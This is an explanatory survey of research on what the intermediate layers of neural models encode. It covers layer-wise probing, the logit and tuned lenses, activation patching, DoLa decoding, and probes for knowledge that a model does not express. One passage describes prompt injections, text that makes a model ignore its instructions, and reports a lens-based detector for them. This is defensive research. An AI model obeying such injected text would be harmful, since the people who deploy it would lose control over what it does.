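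### How the surveys work

Researchers run a task's inputs through each frozen model and record the activations at every layer. For a text or video, they usually average the token states into one list of numbers, called an embedding. They then score each layer's embeddings on the task. For classification, they train a probe on the embeddings. For clustering, they group the embeddings without using labels and check whether the groups match the true classes. For retrieval, they rank items by how similar their embeddings are to the query's.

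The final hidden layer gets the same kind of probe as every other layer, so the comparison is fairer than in many studies of single networks. But the comparison cannot show that an intermediate layer held the right answer and later layers discarded it, because the model's own output does not address the new task. For example, a language model's final hidden layer may be poor for sorting complaints even if the model predicts words well.

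Scoring every layer also makes it easy to overstate the gain. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 60%, and the test set has 500 examples. If the layers' errors were independent, the best measured score would be about 4.5 points too high. Layers of one model mostly make the same errors, but even if they all shared nine tenths of the chance variation, the best score would be about 1.4 points too high. Averages over many tasks are safer, provided the researchers pick one layer for all the tasks.

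### Language models on 32 tasks

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, scored every layer of several language models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict each token from the text before it; BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

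To explain this, Skean and colleagues measured how each layer arranges its representations. Their main measure, prompt entropy, describes how widely the token states of a single text spread out:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the states' total variation that lies along direction i. If four directions hold a quarter each, S is about 1.39. If one direction holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each, S is about 0.17, and the layer has compressed the text almost onto a line.

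They also measured curvature, the average angle between successive steps from one token's state to the next. To measure invariance, they made two garbled copies of each text by splitting words and altering characters, then checked how closely the copies' embeddings matched.

In Pythia, entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. The dip grew during training and was deeper in larger models. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers remove noise while keeping the information that tasks need. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, all their measures were strongly related to task scores, and lower entropy went with better scores.

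This is weak evidence about the cause, because any quantity that dips halfway through a model will correlate with scores that peak there. BERT is also a problem for the explanation, because its intermediate layers outperformed its final layer too, even though its entropy stayed fairly high throughout.

### Why the training objective matters

A simpler explanation is that the final hidden layer serves to predict the next word. Suppose a film review ends "I would never watch it again because the". The final state at "the" has to favour nouns such as "plot" and "acting". The reviewer's opinion helps only a little with that prediction, so training does little to keep the opinion easy to read from the last layers. Averaging the final states over the whole review mostly averages predictions about single words.

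Developers train vision models with many different objectives, so comparing these models can test whether the objective affects which layers work best. Skean and colleagues probed every layer of seven vision models on ImageNet. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image one after another, showed an entropy dip and an accuracy peak in its middle layers, as Pythia did. Accuracy rose all the way to the final layers in the other six, which included a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images, CLIP, DINOv2, and two models that reconstruct hidden patches. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts a sequence piece by piece, is the driving factor behind the middle-layer pattern.

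However, one of the six, AIMv2, had the entropy dip but no accuracy peak in the middle. It also predicts image patches in sequence, but it predicts text as well, and Skean and colleagues suggest that training on text made the difference. An entropy dip is therefore not sufficient for a good middle layer, and BERT shows that it isn't necessary either.

The test data also matter. On 18 image datasets, Odonnat and colleagues found that reading from the best location in the network instead of the final state added 4.4 points on average for a ViT, but only 1.8 for an AIMv2 of the same size. If autoregressive training were the main cause, AIMv2 should have gained more. Some of those gains came from locations inside the last layer, so they do not measure the effect of depth alone.

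*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) surveyed seven models that process video. In six of them, an intermediate layer beat the final one on at least one classification or clustering task. The largest gain was for Gemma 4, a model that generates text. On clustering videos of human actions, its layer 13 scored 0.168 higher than its final layer on V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the clusters match the true classes. On a separate classification task, an intermediate layer of Gemma 4 beat the final one by 8.2 points.

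The version of Qwen3-VL in the survey did best at its final layer. Its developers had trained it to produce embeddings, so its final layer was trained for a task close to the one tested. The two models also differ in size, data and design, and Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the training objective alone.

Their retrieval results support the same explanation. For the five models that can match a written description with a video, the researchers tried every pairing of a text layer with a video layer. The best pairs were at or near the end of the models. Using each model's standard output instead of the best pair lowered a ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 on average. PE-AV Large, which learned to match video with sound and text, still classified actions best from the first of its four video layers.

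### Models of single cells

The best layer can also be in the middle of models trained on objectives other than next-word prediction. Civale, Semeraro and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, tested two models that take the activity levels of a cell's genes as input. The larger, Tahoe-X1, learned by predicting activity levels that its developers had hidden.

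One task was to put developing blood cells in order of maturity. In Tahoe-X1, the order from layer 16 of 24 had a correlation of 0.76 with the reference order, compared with 0.58 for the last layer. Layers 14 to 19 all beat the last one, so a lucky choice of layer can't explain the whole difference. In the smaller model, scFoundation, the second-to-last layer did best, with 0.59 compared with 0.52 for the last. The reference order was itself an algorithm's estimate, and the survey used only one dataset for this task.

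For the other task, Civale and colleagues used immune cells in which experimenters had suppressed individual genes. They checked whether suppressed genes with similar biological effects also had similar embeddings. They report that Tahoe-X1's best layer ranged from the very start of the model to almost the end, depending on how long ago the experimenters had activated the cells.

| Cells | Tahoe-X1: best layer of 24 | Score there | Last layer |
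|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 1 | 0.368 | 0.311 |
| 8 hours after activation | 4 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| 48 hours after activation | 23 | 0.536 | 0.535 |

The position of the best layer is misleading here because, in activated cells, the last layer performed almost as well. Only the resting cells showed a clear advantage for an early layer, and all of them came from one donor.

### How much is there to gain?

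Odonnat and colleagues also surveyed nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The gains from changing layers were much smaller than the largest gains in *Layer by Layer*. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models. "Normalised state" means a token's state after the layer rescales it and before the feedforward network processes it.

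| Model | Final state | Ordinary state at 60% depth | Normalised state at 60% depth | Best point anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

Across the nine models, using the ordinary state at 60% depth instead of the final state changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, or about half a point on average. Using the normalised state at the same depth gained 2.4 points on average and helped in every model. Rescaling cannot add information, so much of that gain probably comes from giving the probe a more convenient input. For example, rescaling stops a few tokens with very large activations from dominating the average over a text.

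Using the normalised state at 60% depth is a simple rule that needs no search, and with it Gemma 3 12B matched EmbeddingGemma, which its developers derived from Gemma 3 specifically to produce embeddings. But Odonnat and colleagues chose both the depth and the step using results from these nine models, so the rule may do somewhat worse on others.

The type of task probably explains part of the difference from *Layer by Layer*. Its tasks included clustering and reranking, which compare embeddings directly and, like k-NN probes, cannot reweight the activations. A final hidden layer can therefore score badly at clustering and still hold information that a linear probe can extract accurately.

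Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, give further evidence that the end of a model retains more information than its answer requires. They showed three vision-language models a picture and asked for a one-word answer to a question, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the picture from the hidden states and from the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token.

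The probes recovered nearly everything from the best hidden layer, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. They recovered little from the logits for "yes" and "no" alone beyond whether the researchers had added noise to the picture. With more of the highest logits, they could reliably tell the sphere's size and material, and to some extent the properties of other objects.

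The logits are weighted sums of the final hidden layer's activations, so a linear probe on that layer could read anything that a linear probe on the logits can, given enough training examples. The last layers of these models kept the sphere's size and material in an easily readable form, although neither was needed to answer the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy risk, because some services show users the top 20 logits.

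### Choosing a layer without labels

With a labelled validation set, one can test every layer. Without labels, choosing a layer requires a property of the representations that predicts how well it will do. In a 2025 talk on their survey, Skean and colleagues recommended the layer with the lowest prompt entropy for autoregressive transformers, and reported that this choice improved performance by 5% to 10%. In the paper, they instead chose the layer with the lowest DiME, one of their invariance measures, and this raised Pythia-410M's average score by 3%.

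Such a rule can be applied without labels, but Skean and colleagues needed labels to find it. They chose the lowest value because low values had correlated with high scores on the same 32 tasks. The video survey suggests that the rule often won't carry over to other models.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a layer on 21 combinations of model and task. For each, they measured the regret, which is how much worse the chosen layer performed than the best one.

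| Rule | Average regret, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 1.43 |
| Always use the final layer | 2.49 |
| Highest covariance effective rank | 3.99 |
| Lowest local dimensionality | 4.47 |
| Highest local dimensionality | 9.97 |

RankMe estimates how many directions a set of embeddings uses. Choosing a layer by RankMe recovered about 43% of what the final layer lost, and did worse than the final layer in only 4 of the 21 cases. Covariance effective rank is based on nearly the same idea but standardises each activation first, and choosing by it did worse than keeping the final layer.

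Local dimensionality estimates the number of directions in which the data vary around each point. Its correlation with performance ranged from −0.94 to +0.96. Even within one model, LCO-Embedding-Omni, the correlation was strongly positive on one video dataset and negative on another, so nobody could know in advance whether to look for high or low values.

RankMe's success also conflicts with the results for Pythia. Layers whose embeddings spread over more directions generally did better in two of the video models, whereas in Pythia-410M the better layers were those whose embeddings spread less across texts. Without labels, a user with a new model can't tell which pattern applies.

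A strong correlation does not make a rule safe either. In retrieval, layer pairs generally did better when the distributions of their text and video embeddings were closer together, with median correlations of about −0.7 and −0.8 on the two datasets. Yet choosing the closest pair lost an average of 0.30 on the ranking score, compared with 0.01 for the models' standard outputs. The distance does not depend on which text belongs to which video. If a layer maps every text and video to nearly the same point, the distributions are close but matching is impossible.

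### Combining layers

Combining layers avoids having to bet on one. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, present a method called LOES, which uses labelled examples of the new task to choose a small set of layers:

1. Fit a linear predictor of the labels to each layer, with a penalty on large weights, and select the layer with the best score.
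2. From every remaining layer, remove whatever a linear map can already reproduce from the selected layers.
3. Measure how well the remainder predicts the errors that are still left, and add the layer with the best score.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the set reaches a size fixed in advance.

From the second round on, the score for a layer is

Loss + α(1 − Iso) + γRed − ηTri,

where lower is better. Loss is the prediction error, and Iso is high when the activations vary about equally in all directions. Red measures overlap with layers already in the set, and Tri measures how far apart the class averages are. The weights α, γ and η set the balance between the terms. A classifier for the new task then reads all the selected layers together.

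Batra and colleagues report that LOES consistently beat standard baselines across several kinds of data, with larger gains in deeper models. Like the method of Di Salvo and colleagues, LOES learns from labelled training examples and then classifies new inputs without needing their labels, so its accuracy is achievable in practice, unlike oracle accuracy.

The layers that LOES selects are less informative about where a model holds its knowledge. On photographs of cars, LOES selected middle layers of CLIP, where the activations varied most evenly. Its score increases directly with even variation, so those layers had an advantage apart from how well they predicted the labels.

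Fine-tuning can undo the benefit. When Batra and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the emoji in tweets, its validation accuracy declined after about 10,000 steps, whether they used the final layer alone or the layers LOES selected. Adding a loss term that keeps the variation even and the class averages apart prevented the decline.

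## Correct answers that appear midway through a language model

Surveys of pretrained models mostly test layers on tasks that the model's own output does not address. When the task is to predict the next word, researchers can use the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the model's output. Sometimes the lens shows the correct answer midway through a model whose output is wrong, and several studies conclude that later layers suppressed that answer. In other experiments, later layers correct wrong answers that appear midway.

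### The logit lens

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the state it receives:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ),

where hₗ is a token's state at layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is what that layer adds. After the last layer, the model rescales the state and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied the same step to earlier states:

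LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ) W_U.

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Because layers only add to the state, a direction that favours "Paris" at the end may already favour it earlier, but training does not guarantee this.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. When they averaged over many texts, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

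Such a bias can mislead when there are only two possible answers. If the lens ranks "dog" above "cat" at some layer regardless of the text, it will score 100% on descriptions of dogs, whatever the model has computed by then.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the lens by adding a learned matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

The tuned lens is trained on ordinary text to make the prediction at each layer match the model's final output as closely as possible. Unlike a probe, it is not trained on correct answers. It was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the model's final output at every depth.

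"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on information that the model itself uses. The experiment erased one direction at a time from the hidden states at layer 18 of Pythia-410M. Erasing directions that had a larger effect on the lens's predictions also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

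In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was right, and features from the logit lens and the tuned lens worked about equally well. Because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, it may show the answer that later layers will produce and hide a temporary one.

### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. The labels were correct in one version and consistently swapped in the other, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. The study covered 14 datasets and 11 models, three of them trained to follow instructions.

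At early layers, the logit lens was about equally accurate whether the prompt contained correct or false examples. The accuracies then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, which was nearly the same for all datasets within a model. In GPT-J, it lay between layers 13 and 14. After this point, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. In all 11 models, an intermediate layer outperformed the output when the examples were false. Kaya and colleagues had described similar behavior in image networks as overthinking.

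The table shows average accuracy for three of the models. "Stopping early" means switching off all layers after the 16th in GPT-J, the 30th in GPT2-XL and the 32nd in GPT-NeoX, which is the same as applying the lens at those layers.

| Model | False examples: output | False examples: stopping early | Correct examples: output | Correct examples: stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
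| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only the gain in GPT-J is clearly larger than chance. Even there, stopping early recovers only 10 of the 28 points lost to the false examples. The gain is still usable, because a user could choose the exit layer in advance without knowing the right answers. One layer works for nearly every dataset and does little harm when the examples are correct.

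To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues switched off parts of GPT-J's late layers. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. Switching off only the late heads gave 47.6% accuracy with false examples, almost the same as removing the late layers entirely. Switching off only the late feedforward networks gave 38.0%.

They then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, and picked the five strongest using a toy dataset. Disabling those five, about 1% of the heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false and correct examples on the 14 real datasets. It reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct, and disabling five random heads barely helped. When only half the examples were false, disabling the five chosen heads closed the gap by about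 15% on average.

Whether the model lost knowledge depends on the task the prompt sets. If 40 examples consistently label positive reviews "negative", then "negative" is arguably the right label for the next positive review. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the words "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", early layers given false examples did no better than chance. The correct answers midway therefore seem to come from the ordinary meaning of the label words, before the model has taken the examples into account. If so, the later layers add information about the prompt, and the harm comes from the false examples in it.

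Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern with the tuned lens in BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models. The effect was modest on a dataset about how pairs of sentences relate, where accuracy peaked at 40% to 45% in an early layer and then fell to chance.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also uses the lens to detect prompt injections, text inserted into a prompt to make the model ignore its instructions. The detector learned what normal prompts look like from the lens's predictions at every layer of Pythia-12B. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler detector that measured how unusual the state was at one middle layer did at least as well on all but one task. Intermediate layers can therefore help detect prompt injections, but this experiment doesn't show that decoding them into words helps.

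### When even the control loses the answer

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme result. The prompts contained eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens had an accuracy of about 100% at layers 9 to 11. With the misleading labels, its accuracy dropped to 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

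But accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49% with balanced labels. If the lens reading is accurate, the model discards about half of its correct answers even when nothing in the prompt misleads it. Alternatively, the lens may favour "dog" at those layers. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that always favoured that word would score 100% in both conditions.

Liu argues that comparing the two conditions controls for any such bias, because both use the same lens and the same target word. The comparison supports the claim that misleading labels have a large effect after layer 11, but it doesn't show that the model had recognised a dog by then. Descriptions of cats would test this directly, because a lens that was merely biased towards "dog" would get them wrong at the same layers. Llama probably does recognise the dogs at some layer, since it was right at least 90% of the time with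 no examples in the prompt.

In another of Liu's experiments, the examples had assorted nonsense labels such as "foo" and "bar". Four models gave those labels 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. This suggests that the later layers treat the labels in the prompt as the list of permitted answers. Placing one correctly labelled example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, a simple remedy that doesn't require reading any layers.

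### Changing a layer instead of reading it

Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects the output. It takes two prompts that lead to different answers and moves activations from one run to the other:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, which leads to the desired answer, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which leads to a different answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing the activations at one layer or component with the saved ones.
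4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how far the output moves back.

The share of the effect restored is

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted),

where m is a measure such as the probability of the desired answer. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it restores the clean result. A negative value means the patch made the answer less likely.

A lens can decode an intermediate state as "dog" even if that state has no effect on what the model does next. Replacing the state provides stronger evidence because the model's own later layers process the change. If the answer changes, the original state must have influenced it.

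Liu replaced the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers, with those from a run with correct labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost matching the 0.443 in the correct run. Of all 560 possible sets of three layers, only one did better, and the average set restored 18% of the effect. The effect was more spread out in Llama-3.2-1B, where the five best layers together restored 89% but no single layer restored more than 7%.

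These results show where the misleading labels act, but not that a correct answer was already present and later layers overwrote it. The patched activations come from a run with correct labels, so they may bring the answer with them. Switching off the heads that Liu had identified as promoting "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and reduced accuracy with balanced labels.

### Counting letters

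*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting how many times a letter occurs in a word, without a misleading prompt. The correct counts were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

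Linear probes did much better, recovering the count at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words they had not been trained on. They succeeded whether or not the model's answer was right. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the correct count but fail to express it.

The probes alone can't establish this. Testing them on new words rules out memorised answers, but a probe could still have learned to count letters from information about spelling. The accuracy is also hard to judge. For letters that rarely repeat within a word, a probe may have had only two counts to choose between, so guessing would be right half the time. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information may never reach that position.

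To find out what happens next, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each step they measured

Δ_p = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer).

In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feedforward network widened this gap by about 7.5 percentage points, while the last attention step widened it by only 0.2 points. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention step widened it by about 9 points and the last feedforward network by about 8. Datta and colleagues call these components negative circuits because they appear to suppress the correct count.

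However, the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct counts had to widen at some layer, because the experiment used only prompts that the model answered incorrectly. The wrong count therefore always has the higher probability at the output. In early layers, the lens usually gives both counts almost no probability, so the gap starts near zero. It can then widen because the wrong count gains probability, without the correct count losing any. Comparing these prompts with ones the model answered correctly would show whether the last layers treat the two cases differently.

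Activation patching gave only limited support. One attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a consistently negative effect (R around −0.10 to −0.15). No head specialised in passing the count along, and small positive effects were scattered over many layers. The most cautious reading is that these models hold enough information about spelling for a probe to count letters, but haven't learned to count them reliably themselves. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions in the study showed the same pattern.

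### Wrong answers that later layers correct

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looked for the opposite pattern in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 278 pairs of short contexts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. One context might say that a rule permits something and the other that it forbids it, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. For each context, the margin at layer l is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Deng then subtracts one margin from the other:

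D(l) = margin_a(l) − margin_b(l).

If the lens always favours "yes", it raises both margins equally and the bias cancels, which solves the problem with Liu's lens readings. The sign of D at the last layer gives the model's decision. When that decision is right, as it was on at least 97% of the pairs, an opposite sign at an earlier layer means that the earlier layer leans towards the wrong answer.

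In the middle layers, D often had the wrong sign, and the sign became correct only near the end. Deng confirmed this by moving mid-layer states into a neutral prompt and letting the model continue from there. The transplanted states pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the method. In Llama-3-8B, the average dip towards the wrong answer was 0.72 with the raw logit lens but 0.023 with the transplant test, so most of the apparent dip was an artefact of the lens, at least on these pairs. In a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, the dip in the transplant test was about 0.30. On a second task, working out who did what to whom, Llama's dip in the transplant test was 0.29.

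The tuned lens made the dip smaller when it was trained on text like the test pairs, but not when it was trained on general text. This fits the concern that a tuned lens can learn to predict the later correction.

To test whether late layers correct the answers, Deng switched off what the last 15% of layers add. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% changed their answer, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On the second task, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The late layers do correct some errors, but most pairs with large dips kept their answer without them, so much of the correction must happen earlier.

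The measurement is practical because it compares each layer with the model's own decision and needs no correct answers. When Deng compressed the late layers by approximating their weights with simpler matrices, the model's answers were three to seven times as likely to change on pairs with large dips. Large dips didn't predict which answers would change when the weights were rounded to fewer bits, which affects all layers.

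### DoLa: subtracting an earlier prediction

If later layers add factual knowledge, comparing an earlier prediction with the final one should reveal what they added. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, turned this idea into a method for choosing each token. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, needs no further training:

1. Compute the model's final distribution over possible next tokens, q_N, and the logit-lens distribution q_j at each of several earlier layers.
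2. Choose the earlier layer, M, whose distribution differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.
3. Keep only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the highest one. This prevents an implausible token from winning because its probability rose from almost nothing to very little.
4. Score each remaining token by log(q_N / q_M), and apply softmax to the scores.

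Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington State. Its final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 50% and the correct answer, "Olympia", 30%, and all other tokens fall below the cut-off. The earlier layer gave them 50% and 3%. Dividing each final probability by the earlier one gives 1 for "Seattle" and 10 for "Olympia", so DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 10/11, or 91%. DoLa favors the token whose probability grew by the largest factor, on the assumption that this growth reflects knowledge.

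Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model scores the correct option highest. Its MC2 score is the share of probability the model gives to all the true options together.

| Model | MC1: ordinary | MC1: DoLa | MC2: ordinary | MC2: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6% | 32.2% | 40.6% | 63.8% |
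| LLaMA-13B | 28.3% | 28.9% | 43.3% | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8% | 31.1% | 46.9% | 64.6% |

The gains on MC2 were large, but on MC1 only the smallest model clearly improved. Chuang and colleagues consider MC2 more stable because it takes every option into account. But MC2 also depends on how far apart the scores are, which the subtraction changes, so MC1 is a cleaner test of whether the model now prefers the right answer. The gains were smaller on other tasks. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, the four models improved by 1.0 to 4.0 points. DoLa uses labelled validation data to set the range of layers it chooses from, but it needs no labels for new questions.

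In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) repeated the MC1 test on newer models. DoLa raised the score from 22.2% to 27.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.4% to 22.8% for Mistral-7B, and from 19.0% to 19.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of three questions out of 817. In Qwen, DoLa nearly always selected one of the first two layers for the comparison. The lens's predictions at that depth contain little factual information, so subtracting them probably does more to penalise words that already seem likely in the first layers than to isolate knowledge that appears in later ones. Chuang and colleagues had avoided such early layers on TruthfulQA, where validation always favoured the later part of the model.

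### Does factual knowledge grow with depth?

Gao also tested DoLa's assumption by tracking the first token of each correct TruthfulQA answer through the layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of these tokens never entered the logit lens's top ten before the last layer, and the tuned lens gave 85.7%. Across other model families, the logit-lens figure ranged from about 27% for Mistral to 93% for Pythia. On a sentiment task, where the answer is a simple label, the figure for Qwen was 0.5%. Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the end.

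Gao's count, however, combines answers that first appear at the last layer with answers that never appear. Qwen scored only 22% on MC1, so the 85.9% may include many answers that never appear. The first token is also a poor marker for an answer that could begin in several ways. These results are good evidence that correct answers to such questions rarely become readable midway and then disappear, but weaker evidence that the last layer supplies them.

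When the correct answer leads in an earlier layer but loses in the final one, DoLa makes the error worse. Suppose the earlier layer gives "Olympia" 60% and "Seattle" 20%, and the final layer again gives them 30% and 50%. The ratios of final to earlier probability are now 0.5 and 2.5, so DoLa raises "Seattle" from 50% to 83%. The method suits questions on which the correct answer gains probability in late layers, but not prompts such as those of Halawi and Liu, where the false answer gains late.

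The opposite correction, which favours earlier predictions, assumes that the earlier answer is right. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studies models given a picture and text that contradicts it. Intermediate layers often predict the answer the picture supports, and later layers switch to the one in the text. Changing the decoding method recovers the earlier answers without retraining. This helps if the picture is right, but a user with a misleading picture and an accurate caption would want the later answer.

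### Suppression that the user asked for

Late suppression can also be what a user wants. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. To follow the instruction, the model has to suppress the answer it would normally give.

Measured with the logit lens, the forbidden word gained probability only in layers 22 to 27, the last six. Rana examined prompts on which the model would have given the word at least 80% probability without the instruction. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to an average of 22% when the model complied, but kept rising to 86% when it failed. Unlike Datta and colleagues, Rana compared failures with successes, which ruled out the explanation that the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word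 than to "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

Rana then patched in states from runs without the instruction. In cases where the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the state after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, while replacing it after layer 25 raised it by at most 0.07. After the layer 25 replacement, the two remaining layers could still read the instruction from other tokens and suppress the word again. The last two layers therefore did much of the suppressing.

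Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that such pruning is normal in language models, and that the last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features that only add noise. A correct answer that rises and then falls can therefore look just like an answer that the model was told not to give and successfully suppressed. Always restoring the earlier answer would recover some lost facts, but it would also bring back "Paris" when the model had followed the instruction.

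## Does a language model know more than its answer shows?

The logit lens shows which word an intermediate state makes most likely. Researchers have also trained probes to judge whether a language model's written answer is correct. If such a probe can pick out correct answers that the model rarely gives, the model seems to hold knowledge that its output doesn't express. This claim is broader than the claim that final layers discard knowledge, because knowledge missing from the output may still be present in the final hidden layer.

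### Recognising an answer without giving it

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probes' AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the end of the response. The best method based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.75.

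Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This barely improved accuracy on questions the model usually answered correctly, but raised it by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. However, they defined these groups by how often the model was right, so its ordinary accuracy on them was bound to be low. The probes also transferred poorly to other kinds of task, where they rarely did better than the output probabilities.

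Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a formal definition. For each question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible incorrect answer b. The model's knowledge, according to a scoring method S, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (all pairs).

An external method uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

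One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them put the correct answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability of "True", did so in 5. A linear probe on Gemma's hidden states did so in all 8.

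Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had never produced it. K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external method (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

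This is good evidence that a model can recognise an answer it almost never gives. However, the definition requires the probe to beat every external method. The researchers tested only three, and none of those methods learned from labelled answers as the probe did. They also used only one wording per question. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, found that even correct answers often fail when the wording or context changes.

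### Models trained to be wrong about Bob

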